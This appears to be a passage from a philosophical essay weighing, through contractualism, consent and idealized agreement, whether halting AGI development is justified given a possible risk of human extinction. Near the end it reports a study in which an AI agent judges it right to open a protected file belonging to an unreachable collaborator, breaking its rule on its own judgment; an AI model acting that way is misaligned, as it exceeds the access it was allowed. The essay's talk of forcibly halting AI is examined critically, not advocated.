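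Someone killed by AI would have the strongest complaint against Free Development. A 30-year-old nurse, for example, might lose fifty years of life to a technology she never asked for and could not refuse.

A thirty-year-old with a fatal disease that AI would have cured might object just as strongly to Unilateral Halt, because she also loses fifty years. If the actor bombs data centres, the technicians working there also have a complaint, as do people who die in any war that follows.

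Everybody else can object to the power held by an actor strong enough to stop AGI everywhere. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligence that governs people, but it draws on two political philosophers whose arguments also apply to a human actor. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone with the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, so you are not free under a kind master even if he never interferes. David Estlund argues that knowing better than you does not give someone authority over you, so an actor could be correct about AGI and still not be entitled to decide what happens with it.

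Unilateral Halt has a further problem. Scanlon's test applies to principles, so we have to ask what would happen if people in general accepted one. In his example, nobody could rely on a promise if people could break one whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it. Similarly, if people were permitted to stop by force any technology they thought would kill everyone, those who were mistaken would be permitted to act too, and some of them would attack vaccine laboratories. Restricting the permission to people who are right wouldn't help, because the mistaken ones would also think they were right.

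A defender of Unilateral Halt can reply that Scanlon also allows exceptions. Scanlon thinks you may break a promise if that is the only way to help someone in serious need, although nobody can say in advance exactly how serious the need must be. It would be much harder to reject a principle that let people act without authority only when everyone is about to die and no government can act in time. But people would disagree about when those conditions held.

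The nurse has a complaint against Authorised Halt too, because AI might kill her while governments are still negotiating. The patient's complaint is no weaker when a treaty is the cause of the delay to her cure. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt under their draft treaty could last for decades. They concede that it would forgo beneficial AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think that risk is lower than on the world's current path.

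If governments never agree, Authorised Halt leaves developers as free as Free Development does, unless they have a separate duty to stop. Scanlon's remarks on pollution and similar problems suggest that they have at least a duty to help establish an agreement. He thinks that where people need a shared rule and don't have one, it can be wrong not to do your part in establishing it. A company that lobbied against every treaty could hardly use the lack of a treaty as an excuse.

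### Complaints before and after the outcome

So far the nurse has complained as someone AI would kill and the patient as someone it would cure, but nobody knows whether it would do either. Contractualists disagree about how to count a harm that is only possible.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) uses air travel to explain the dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualists. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of being badly hurt by falling aeroplane parts. Ex ante contractualists measure each person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known. A one in a million chance of injury is a small burden, and passengers would lose much more if nobody could fly, so flying is permissible. Ex post contractualists measure complaints by the harm people eventually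 suffer, without discounting it for having been unlikely. About ten people can be expected to be badly hurt, and each of their injuries would be much worse than any passenger's lost holiday, so flying seems wrong.

Most people find that hard to accept. Aaron James, who defends the ex ante view, objects that on the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day". Johann Frick makes a similar point about mass vaccination. Offering a vaccine seems permissible if it is in everyone's interest beforehand, even if it is almost certain to kill a few people. Scanlon took the ex post side in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to the ex ante view or to a mixture of the two.

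The ex ante view also has awkward results. Suppose a hundred people are working in a field with one buried mine, which will seriously injure one of them. Only one other person can disarm it, and he will certainly catch pneumonia if he does. The injury is ten times worse than pneumonia, but each worker has only a 1% chance of it, so each worker's complaint is a tenth as strong as his. The ex ante view therefore permits him to leave the mine, which seems wrong.

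*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) offers a compromise that depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. In one case, a government can save millions of people only by causing a man in Florida to lose a leg or by releasing dust over California. The dust will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, the one with a particular gene. Steuwer thinks that person has a full complaint, which outweighs the loss of a leg, because they are certain to die if the dust is released. This holds even though nobody knows who has the gene and each Californian seems to have only a one in forty million chance of death. In another case, a truly random roulette wheel picks the victim. Nobody is certain to die until the wheel stops, so Steuwer would discount every Californian's complaint.

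A patient who already has a fatal disease resembles the Californian with the gene. We have to discount her complaint for the chance that AI would not have cured her, but not for the chance that she will stay healthy, since she is already ill even if her doctors have not diagnosed her yet.

Extinction is different, because either everybody dies or nobody does. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this makes even ex post complaints weak. Suppose that 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of dying from a disease. If their risks are independent, we expect 5,000 deaths, and ex post contractualists can treat these as about 5,000 full complaints. But if the disease will kill either all of them or none, we shouldn't expect 5,000 deaths. Everyone has a complaint of death, but we have to discount each one to 0.005% of its full strength. Curran says that the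 risks from AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes all have this structure.

So the ex post view is stricter about aeroplanes, which are almost certain to hurt somebody, than about a technology with a 10% chance of killing everybody. This result looks backwards, and it follows from refusing to add complaints together. It is some reason to doubt that Scanlon's test can handle extinction.

### What happens to the three principles

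Suppose the nurse is healthy and can expect to live another fifty years. The patient will die in two years, but she could also expect fifty if she were cured. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that AGI would arrive almost immediately without a halt, that a halt would remove the danger, and that a safe AGI would have an even chance of curing the patient in time.

If there is a 10% chance that AGI kills everyone, on the ex ante view the nurse loses an average of five years under Free Development. Without a halt, the patient has a 45% chance of living fifty years, a 45% chance of living two years and a 10% chance of dying almost at once, or about 23 years on average. With a halt she has two years, so she would lose about 21, and her complaint is much stronger than the nurse's.

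If the chance of extinction is 50%, the nurse loses 25 years under Free Development and the patient loses about 11 under a halt, so the nurse now has the stronger complaint. Geoffrey Hinton's two figures for the risk therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The result also depends on the chance of a cure. If that chance is one in ten rather than one in two, then at a 10% risk of extinction the patient loses only about four years under a halt, and the nurse's complaint is slightly stronger.

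It is hard to believe that one patient's 50% chance of a cure could make it permissible to impose a 10% risk of death on everyone else. Derek Parfit made much the same objection to Scanlon. If we can either give one person forty more years of life or give that person and a million others five more years each, Scanlon's restriction on adding up different people's complaints implies that we should choose the forty years, which Parfit thought clearly false.

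Some contractualists therefore add complaints together when they are not too unequal. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggests that a contractualist could give priority to sparing a thousand people a 49% chance of death each over sparing one person a 50% chance. A loss of five years is not trivial beside a loss of 21, so on this view the complaints of billions of nurses might outweigh the patient's. But the complaints of all the other patients would have to be counted too.

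Contractualists who write about extinction usually conclude that preventing it is a low priority. Curran and Rethink Priorities both argue that a typical project lowers each person's risk by a tiny amount, while money for malaria nets or medical treatment can greatly improve somebody's chances. That argument does not apply to a decisive halt. If supporters are right about the danger, a halt might cut each person's risk of death from 10% to almost zero, a bigger benefit than most medicine would give them. But a supporter who thinks the risk is one in a million, and wants a halt for the sake of trillions of future people, cannot use Scanlon's theory to justify it.

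On the ex post view, the complaint about extinction is about as strong as before, since we discount it by the same 10% or 50%. Other complaints become stronger. Free Development would almost certainly lead to somebody's death even if AGI never threatened humanity, perhaps because a system gave bad medical advice or helped a poisoner. That victim has a full complaint. If AI can speed up medicine, so does somebody who dies during a halt from a disease that AI would have cured. So does a technician who dies when somebody bombs a data centre. If James is right that complaints of death always prevail on this view, they defeat every principle here.

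The choice between Unilateral Halt and Authorised Halt depends on different probabilities. The patient loses about as much under either if both succeed. The nurse gains more from Unilateral Halt if governments are slow. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a treaty has an even chance of arriving in time, insisting on a treaty leaves her with a 5% chance of death. We have to weigh that risk against the chance that a forcible halt starts a war and the chance that the actor is wrong about AGI. We do not need to discount people's complaint about the actor's power by the probability of interference, because on Pettit's definition they lose their freedom as soon as the actor has the capacity to interfere.

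If a treaty has a good chance, Authorised Halt seems the harder of the two to reject, since it gives the nurse most of the protection without putting her under anybody's unchecked power. If a treaty has almost no chance, she could reasonably reject Authorised Halt because it would amount to Free Development. Supporters and opponents of a forcible halt disagree about a treaty's chances.

### Whose probability to use

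Disagreement is still a problem for Scanlon's test, even though the test depends on reasons instead of votes. Once we discount complaints by how likely the harm is, somebody has to supply the probability, and people disagree about it.

Suppose each person uses her own estimate of the chance that AGI kills everyone. The nurse puts it at 50%, so she complains that she would lose 25 years under Free Development. The patient puts it at 1%, so she complains that she would lose about 24 years under a halt. Neither has any reason to withdraw her complaint, because each thinks the other is wrong about the facts.

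We might use the experts' figure instead. Scher and colleagues report that many experts think there is around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but that experts disagree. The nurse could fairly ask why she must stake her life on the average of their conflicting estimates. The patient could ask why people who work on AI risk should count as the experts.

Scanlon asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want, ignoring individual quirks and using commonly available information. This method works for crossing the road, because everyone can look up how many pedestrians die, but there is no such record for AGI.

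Steuwer distinguishes credences, which are people's degrees of confidence, from chances, which are facts about the world regardless of what anybody believes. If complaints depend on chances, the nurse and the patient can't both be right. His cases are mainly about who will be harmed, whereas the uncertainty with AGI is about whether it will harm everyone, but we could extend the idea. If methods of building AGI already in use are bound to produce a system that kills everybody, the nurse has a full complaint even though most people think the risk is small, and if those methods are bound to be safe, she has none. On this view, there is a definite answer to whether she has a complaint, but nobody can yet know what it is.

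The claim that nobody could reasonably reject a halt is underspecified until we say whose probability to use. If we use the real probability, it may be impossible to know whether the claim is true.

The ex post view has the same problem. Ex post contractualists can ignore probabilities when somebody is almost certain to be harmed, as with air travel, but people disagree about whether AGI is almost certain to kill us. Some ex post contractualists would consider a victim's complaint in advance only when they know there will be a victim. Steuwer argues that this distinction is arbitrary. If a coin toss is certain to harm one of two people, adding a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody should not change whether we may toss it. He thinks ex post contractualists should discount complaints by the chance that the harm does not happen, which requires a probability too.

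### If every principle can be rejected

Thomas Nagel thinks that in some situations there may be no principles that everybody has to accept. His example is aid to the very poor, where any principle will either require more of the rich or give less to the poor than they can reasonably accept from their own point of view. The nurse and the patient may be in the same position, since it isn't obviously unreasonable to refuse to die for somebody else's cure or safety.

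A strict reader of Scanlon would reply that one of the two complaints must be larger, and that the person with the smaller one should give way. But this is hard to believe when both burdens are terrible and nearly equal. We would not expect a man who faces one day less than a hundred years of agony to withdraw his complaint because someone else faces the full hundred. Scanlon himself mentions the possibility that we cannot satisfy morality's aim of being justifiable to everyone.

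If Nagel is right about AGI, what people may do depends on how we word the test, though neither wording requires them to leave things as they are. On Scanlon's wording, an act is wrong only if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. If there are no such principles, no act can break them, so developers may build AGI and anyone may bomb them for building it. On Rethink Priorities' wording, an act is wrong if somebody else could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Then it is wrong to build AGI and wrong to stop it, and a government that could stop it may also act wrongly by doing nothing.

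Developers often start from their freedom to do research and expect anyone who wants to interfere to justify it. Supporters of a halt start from people's freedom from new and deadly risks and expect developers to justify imposing them. Nagel gives a reason to doubt that either side is entitled to its starting point. In a review of Nagel's book *Equality and Partiality*, Cohen (1993) explains that Nagel wants citizens to hold society responsible for what it allows as well as for what it does, at least in matters such as income, education and health. On this view, deciding not to interfere needs as much justification as interfering. A government would have to justify itself to the nurse if it let companies build AGI, and to the patient if it stopped them.

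For some other purposes, Nagel keeps the distinction between doing and allowing, so this argument does not obviously extend to a private laboratory. A laboratory that could stop its rivals by force may still need a stronger justification for attacking them than for leaving them alone.

Cohen explains that Nagel requires unanimity on the system by which a society makes decisions, not on each decision. The nurse and the patient might both be unable to reasonably reject a fair procedure, even though one of them will hate the result. This favours Authorised Halt, because it is the only one of the three principles that includes a procedure.

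People can also disagree reasonably about majority rule, the obvious way to settle the question. Estlund describes Jeremy Waldron as holding that reasonable disagreement about justice is so deep that there is no moral basis for letting judges overrule majorities. But the patient might say that no majority is entitled to vote away her only chance of survival, and the nurse might say the same about a majority that votes to take the risk. There is also no world legislature to hold the vote. Governments could sign a treaty, but many of them do not answer to their own citizens.

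### Whether the lack of consent counts equally against a halt

Opponents of superintelligence often argue that nobody has given its developers permission. According to *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, someone who bets on a technology that could destroy the world is betting the lives of people who have never heard of AI and never agreed to the bet, which is an act of aggression whether things go well or badly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre stresses that companies are taking this risk for commercial reasons and under almost no government oversight, which he calls unprecedented. Rost cites Aguirre, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the view that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition.

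The argument is powerful, but some risks must be permissible without the consent of everyone exposed to them. Pedestrians have not all agreed to let other people drive, and an Amish farmer under a flight path has not agreed to the aeroplanes and gets nothing from them. One reply is that the farmer benefits from a general freedom to live as he chooses, even when this puts others at small risk. Developers can claim the same freedom only if the risk from superintelligence is small.

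Compensation makes air travel easier to justify too. Endörfer thinks a farmer who loses an arm to falling debris should be compensated for the full loss, and objects that the ex ante view can explain only a payment discounted by how unlikely the accident was. A company that caused human extinction could not compensate anyone. A government that halted AGI could pay investors and engineers for their losses, but it could not compensate a patient who died waiting for a cure.

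That patient has not consented to a halt either. If imposing anything so serious on people without their consent is wrong, then a halt is also wrong, and every option is forbidden, as in Nagel's case.

A supporter of a halt can answer that a developer puts people at risk, while a halting actor withholds a possible benefit from them. Suppose a chemist upstream of a town is trying to make a drug, and his work might poison the river. The townspeople who drink from the river have a claim that he should not endanger them. A sick woman who wants the drug has no similar claim that he should continue at their expense, so if the town stops him, she loses a chance she was never entitled to.

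This seems right if the danger to the river is serious, because the lack of consent then counts more heavily against the chemist than against the people who stop him. But if there is almost no danger, the town has taken away a sick woman's best hope for little gain in safety, and she can fairly complain that nobody asked her. People who disagree about the risk from AGI will therefore disagree about whose consent is missing.

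Even if the danger is serious, the chemist example supports the town's right to stop the chemist, but doesn't give that right to any individual with the means to do it. A stranger who blew up the laboratory and forbade anyone to rebuild it would be deciding for the whole town without permission. Someone who condemns AGI developers for deciding for everyone without permission could consistently support a halt by treaty. To support a halt imposed by a single actor that asked nobody, they would have to say that the danger was too urgent to wait for permission. They reject that kind of excuse from developers who say that a rival will build AGI first.

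## Whose agreement counts, and under what imagined conditions

A supporter of a halt on AGI who says that humanity would agree to it has no signed treaty that lists the parties, so he has to choose whose agreement counts. He also has to decide how much to assume those people know and how well they think. Either choice can change whether they would agree.

### Children, future people and people yet to be conceived

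The answer may depend on which ages we count, even among people now alive. Suppose again that AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. An 85-year-old woman who can expect six more years loses about seven months on average if AGI is built, and AI medicine might give her another ten years. Her five-year-old great-grandson can expect eighty more years, so he loses eight years on average. He would also be only fifteen at the end of a ten-year halt, with plenty of time to benefit from AGI afterwards. If people care mainly about their own lives, counting children makes a halt easier to accept.

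A five-year-old has no view about AGI. If we imagine him informed and able to weigh the evidence, we are imagining him as an adult, and his adult character has not formed yet.

Future people are a harder case still, and at about 130 million births a year, those born over the next sixty-odd years will outnumber everyone alive today. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that we cannot appeal to their consent in any form. He is writing about heritable genetic changes, which some critics oppose because later generations have not consented to them. A person who doesn't exist yet cannot consent, and Gunderson thinks it makes no more sense to say that she is failing to consent. Her approval after the fact would come too late, just as deciding you don't mind that somebody stole your bicycle doesn't change the fact that he stole it.

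Hypothetical consent makes sense for an unconscious patient because we may know her values. Gunderson denies that we can coherently say what people not yet born would consent to at the time we decide. If we ask what they would say once they are born, we are asking about approval after the decision. A proxy can decide as someone would have decided only if that person once had views and the proxy knows them. For anyone else, the proxy can only judge what would be best for them, which doesn't involve their consent. Gunderson also doesn't think we can presume consent to things that everybody seems to have reason to want, because we can always imagine someone who would refuse. For example, a person with things they want to forget might refuse a better memory.

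Some of Gunderson's argument seems too strong. We can sensibly ask whether people in 2080 would agree to our leaving leaky barrels of nuclear waste under their houses, and they obviously wouldn't. Imagining one person who refuses also shows only that agreement wouldn't be unanimous. But Gunderson is right that we can't predict how new technology will shape people's values, and this matters more for AGI than for nuclear waste. Somebody born in 2080 under a halt might think of AGI as we think of nerve gas, while somebody born into a world that safe AGI had freed from disease might be appalled that anyone ever considered a halt.

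People yet to be conceived raise a further problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. We can't settle whether to have a halt by consulting them, because their existence depends on the choice. A halt would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it. Different people would exist under each option, and those with good lives would have reason to be glad of whichever option led to their existence. If AGI kills everyone, there will be no future people to consult.

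Gunderson's argument also works against the claim that AGI developers wrong future generations by acting without their consent. He thinks only those who are in some sense able to consent have a right not to be treated without it. He cites the bioethicist Søren Holm, who points out that people choose which country to live in without consulting their descendants. Gunderson would have us protect moral agency instead, by making sure that those who come after us can reflect on moral reasons and act on them, whatever they value. This standard counts against both an AGI that keeps people as pets and a halt that needs a permanent police state, but it does not depend on what anybody would agree to.

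The claim that humanity would agree makes most sense as a claim about people now alive. When they decide, they can consider the interests of children and future people without treating those people as having agreed.

### Informed, rational or changed in their values

Three people might oppose a halt for different reasons. The first has only ever used a chatbot to write emails and doesn't know that AI systems can act on their own. The second accepts every step of the argument for danger but rejects the conclusion because it frightens him. The third understands the argument but doesn't care what happens after his death. To get their agreement, we would need to imagine the first better informed, the second more rational, and the third with different values.

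Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article crazy88 co-wrote for the online forum LessWrong, describes a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. He does not really want the bleach, so telling him about it serves an aim he already has. Making the third opponent care about posterity gives him a new aim, and whoever chose his new values is then largely responsible for his agreement. David Enoch worries that the word "rational" may already contain the answer.

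Even "informed" can mean either knowing everything or knowing only the evidence available now. People who knew everything would know whether AGI was going to kill us. They would almost certainly accept a halt if it was, and probably refuse one if it wasn't. They might agree with one another easily, but nobody can say what they would agree on without first knowing how dangerous AGI is. People who had only the current evidence would be in the same position as today's experts, who disagree.

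Full information can also take away the reason for wanting a halt. Crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. He has reason to look up when the film starts, but a version of him who knew everything would not want to, because he would already know. Similarly, many people want a halt so that there is time to find out whether anyone can make AGI safe, and somebody who already knew would not need the time. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by asking what the ideal version of a person would advise the real one to do.

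### Whether an ideal adviser can speak for the real person

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. These accounts hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she fully understood the lives open to her. Sobel thinks you can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one may leave you unable to experience another without bias. A man who enters a monastery after twenty years of gambling will experience life there differently from a man who enters at eighteen. So what a person would want once fully informed may depend on the order in which she tries out the lives.

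She might avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and remembering them all at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the whole process might drive her insane. He also points out that a person has a different ideal adviser at every age, and that these advisers may disagree. And an adviser used to perfection might see the real person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that the real person would be better off dead.

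The order in which people learn things could easily affect whether they would agree to a halt. Suppose a woman has to understand both what it is like to lose a child to a disease that AI would have cured and what it is like to live where machines do everything better than people. If she learns about the loss first, everything she then learns about the machines may seem unimportant. But she may lose the attachment to human work that would have made her want a halt if she first experiences a lifetime among the machines.

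Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Sobel in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that the right judgment of a life is the one you would make after living it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he does not want anyone to count that as a reason to give him some. He would rather judge experiences by his present values than by how he would see them while having them. This removes the need to live every life, but it gives more weight to the values a person happens to start with.

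The writer Gwern argues in *Against Utilitarianism* that Sobel's objections work only if the adviser must never make a mistake. One commenter there adds that we can already compare some lives without trying both, since a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up by baboons. Most people can compare survival with extinction just as easily. Comparing a ten-year halt with a 10% risk is harder, and that is closer to what people disagree about.

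Another commenter thinks an account of a good life need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head as bald or not bald. If some informed versions of you prefer one life and others prefer another, perhaps neither life is better. This view is sensible for well-being but less helpful to someone seeking permission for a halt, because a person whose informed versions disagree about a halt hasn't agreed to one, even hypothetically.

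Connie Rosati doubts that the adviser speaks for the real person at all. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, she makes two objections. The first is that what is good for you must connect with what you care about. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to feel what they feel. But the woman may lack that ability, and then the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Likewise, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary version of herself loves it.

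Rosati also objects that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality left with which to prefer either. Kurt Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also notes that her arguments affect only accounts that require people to know everything, and that Rosati might accept one based on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. In a related argument, Rosati claims that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so ignore her ideals about who to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that we can count those ideals among her motives.

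Rosati's first objection seems the more serious one for a halt, because defenders of a halt tell their opponents, "You would agree." Suppose an engineer cares about his work and his family and not much about strangers. His adviser has felt what it would be like for eight billion people to die, and so wants a halt. The engineer can reply that the adviser is somebody else. Telling him facts he could take in as he is would avoid this objection, but he might still refuse.

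### When it makes sense to idealize

According to Enoch, whether something hypothetical can replace something actual depends on why we wanted the actual thing and whether the hypothetical one serves the same purpose. A thirsty man wants water to quench his thirst, and the water he would have had if it had rained does not do that even partly. But suppose we say that a thing is red when it looks red, and then find that it looks brown under a street lamp. It may be reasonable to say instead that red things are those that would look red in good light, depending on why we connected colour with how things look in the first place.

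In an earlier paper, Enoch argued that philosophers who say our desires determine what is good for us usually fail this test. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes Enoch's example of a watch. You have reason to put a fresh battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would never need correcting. Similarly, if our desires make things good, it is hard to see why we should improve the desires first.

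David Sobel attacked full-information accounts in 1994 but later defended the practice of idealizing. He says the point of giving people information is to make sure they want the thing itself, not a mistaken picture of it. To find out which ice cream you like best, a careful tester would have you taste them all when equally hungry and with no toothpaste in your mouth. The tester need not think there is a right answer apart from what you like. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the results they wanted, since critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

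This last defence doesn't help someone who says confidently that informed people would accept a halt. They claim to know the result, so we can fairly ask whether they chose the conditions to produce it.

Whether idealization passes Enoch's test here depends on why we want people's actual agreement to a halt. If we want it as a sign that a halt would be good for them, we have reason to ask what they would say with better information, because that answer would be a more reliable sign. If we want it because a halt is their decision to make, an answer they would have given can't replace their actual answer, for the reason Enoch gives when he writes about sovereignty. We might also want agreement because a halt works only if people comply with it. Idealization doesn't secure compliance, since engineers who would support a halt after a year of ideal reflection could still set up a secret laboratory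 tomorrow.

### What coherent extrapolated volition does with conflict

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which idealizes everyone at once, as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would model how each living person makes decisions, replace false beliefs in the model with true ones, let the model reflect, and then look for shared wishes. Yudkowsky starts with people now alive because the result would also take animals or future generations into account if those people would want that on reflection.

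CEV combines all three kinds of improvement. Knowing more adds information, thinking faster adds reasoning, and growing up further together changes people's values. The last is probably the hardest to specify, because people who grow up together can come to agree in different ways. For example, two brothers may agree about religion because they talked it over for years or because the older one always got his way.

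Yudkowsky does not assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree, and the AI is supposed to act only where they cohere. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who have it, and blocking an action should be easier than getting one approved. In his example, 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference might block 60% with a weak, muddled one.

A rule of doing nothing when people conflict makes sense for an AI deciding whether to change the world. It is much harder to apply to a halt, because if nobody acts, the companies go on building AGI. The outcome could depend on whether humanity's wishes must cohere in favour of stopping or in favour of continuing, since a determined tenth of humanity could prevent a halt in the first case and a different tenth could prevent AGI in the second.

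People considering a halt also can't use CEV to decide whether anyone should build a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to carry out the procedure.

Crazy88 and a co-author note that CEV is a method of finding out what people value, while ideal-adviser theories define it. A method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, but a definition has to be right in every case. So a government can accept some error if it treats a guess about humanity's extrapolated wishes as one piece of evidence for a halt, but if it claims humanity's permission, the agreement has to exist.

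### Whether reflection leads to a single place

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* considers the view that you ought to value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He argues that there are many ways to idealize a person. You could reflect alone or with friends, for a decade or a million years, reading the same books in a different order, and you might end up with different values each time. Your present attitudes may not determine which of these routes is right, and to ask an idealized version of yourself, you would first need to know which version to ask. Carlsmith concludes that at some point you may have to decide what to value, because there is nothing further to discover.

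If Carlsmith is right, the claim that humanity would agree to a halt may be indeterminate as well as unknowable. Suppose a man would favour a halt after reflecting in one way and oppose it after reflecting in another, with no mistake in either case. Both answers would be his, so even with a perfect simulation of him we could not identify one as his real answer.

Even if reflection could lead people to different views overall, they might still reach the same conclusion about a halt. After a century of reflection, they might disagree about God, art and animals but all think that nobody should risk killing everyone for profit. This is a prediction, and experiments that test whether people converge are more relevant to it than philosophy is.

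Crazy88 and a co-author try to combine the different end points by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They imagine a parliament of many versions of one person, each starting from a different time and developing along a different path. The members vote and trade, and the result counts as what the person wants. Crazy88 and the co-author admit that somebody has to choose the members, and that if most possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". One reader asked why a parliament should settle disagreements inside a person when people don't accept it as the final answer to disagreements between them. Yudkowsky called it the best model anyone had offered, but different voting rules could still give a different result.

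### One person and two briefings

Suppose Ruth, a bus driver, has never thought about AGI. One accurate briefing would begin with the arguments about extinction and how many experts take them seriously. Another would begin with the diseases that AI might cure and how often people have wrongly predicted disaster. She would accept a ten-year halt after the first and refuse it after the second. Nobody actually briefs her, so whether she would have agreed if accurately informed depends on which briefing we imagine.

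A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different, and philosophers disagree about cases like this. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we should consider the possible situations where the "if" part is true, pick the one most like the real situation, and see what happens there. He assumes that there is exactly one such situation. Ruth either agrees in it or doesn't, so either "she would agree" or "she would refuse" must be true.

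David Lewis denied that there must be a single situation most similar to the actual one. If the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither change seems a bigger departure from reality. Lewis held that "she would agree" is true only if she agrees in all the most similar situations. Ruth agrees after one briefing and refuses after the other, so if the two briefings are equally close to what actually happened, it is false that she would agree and false that she would refuse, though it is true that she might do either.

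Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. If you say that Ruth would have agreed and a friend thinks you are wrong, he will naturally say, "No, she wouldn't have." He is unlikely to say that she neither would nor wouldn't have. But Stalnaker also accepted that there may be no fact about which of two situations is closest. In that case it is true that Ruth would either agree or refuse, but neither "she would agree" nor "she would refuse" is definitely true.

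The dispute matters less for a halt than it first appears, because on neither view could an actor truthfully say that Ruth would have agreed. Lewis would call that claim false, and Stalnaker would call it neither true nor false. The actor might be able to say that she would probably have agreed, if most accurate briefings would have persuaded her, but he would need some way of counting briefings.

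He could also say which briefing he has in mind. "Ruth would agree after the first briefing" is true, but he has chosen the briefing that gives the answer he wants, and an opponent can do the same with the other one. Giving her both would be fairer. If she would agree whichever came first, the difficulty disappears. If her answer depends on the order, and neither order is better, the question has no single answer even when both briefings are complete.

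Humanity could still agree even if Ruth's answer is indeterminate. Suppose 55% of people would accept a halt after any accurate briefing, 20% would refuse after any, and the remaining 25% are like Ruth. Then a majority would agree, however we count the people like Ruth. But if 40% would accept after any briefing and 35% would refuse after any, support could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, so whether a majority would agree is indeterminate. If agreement must be unanimous, the people like Ruth make no difference in either case, because one person who would refuse after any briefing makes the claim that humanity would agree false.

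An actor who wants to rely on hypothetical consent should count only people who would agree after any accurate briefing, regardless of the order in which it presents the facts. This standard is demanding, but it prevents him from getting the result he wants through how he writes the briefing.

### Computing an agreement

Researchers have recently proposed that AI systems could estimate what people would agree to, without waiting for a superintelligence. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI should use quick rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation between everyone affected when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They measure how good an arrangement is by its Nash product, which multiplies together what each person gains from it:

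Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δu₁(x) is how much better off the first person is under arrangement x than with no agreement, and the other terms measure the same gain for everyone else. The AI tries to maximize the product of these gains minus a penalty for the resources used to work it out.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, half of them easy and half hard. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Following the rule works well in the easy cases, but in the hard ones breaking it benefits everyone, including the person it protects. Models that simulated a negotiation answered nearly all the cases of both kinds correctly, while models that only followed rules did much worse on the hard ones. But the researchers themselves decided which answers were right, and they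 built the hard cases so that the absent person gains. Hypothetical consent is least controversial in such cases, whereas a halt is difficult because some people would lose by it.

The Nash product also depends on what happens without an agreement. Take the nurse and the patient again, with a 10% risk of extinction from AGI and an even chance of a cure if AGI is safe. Suppose a licensing system would halve that risk without delaying the cure. The table shows how many years each can expect on average.

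| Arrangement | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Race to build AGI | 45 | 23.4 |
| Licensing | 47.5 | 24.7 |
| Halt | 50 | 2 |

Whether the nurse and the patient end up with a halt depends on what happens if they fail to agree, even though their interests don't change. If the race continues by default, licensing gives the nurse 2.5 more years and the patient 1.3, so the product of their gains is 3.25. The patient would never agree to a halt, because she would lose more than 21 years. If a halt is the default, the nurse loses under both alternatives and refuses them, so the halt stands.

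The Nash product is even less helpful with eight billion people, because it is zero if any one person gains nothing, however much everyone else gains. This gives each person something close to a veto, and any worldwide policy on AGI will leave someone worse off than they would have been without it.

Simulating a negotiation also requires knowing what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people don't always have preferences waiting to be found. They construct them from their reasons and values, sometimes while they are deciding, and some of those values may be impossible to measure on a common scale. An AI also can't infer preferences from behaviour alone. The paper cites work showing that the same behaviour fits both a person trying to get what he wants and a person trying to avoid it, so the AI has to assume something about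 how people reason before it can learn anything about what they want. If Ruth has never thought about AGI, a simulation of her may give her an opinion she doesn't have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that the people affected have negotiated for its particular role, to one powerful AI that follows humanity's combined preferences. This is an attractive way to live with disagreement about what a good tutor or medical assistant should do. But it can't settle disagreement about a halt, because if a country that wants AGI gets it, its neighbour has to live in a world with AGI too.

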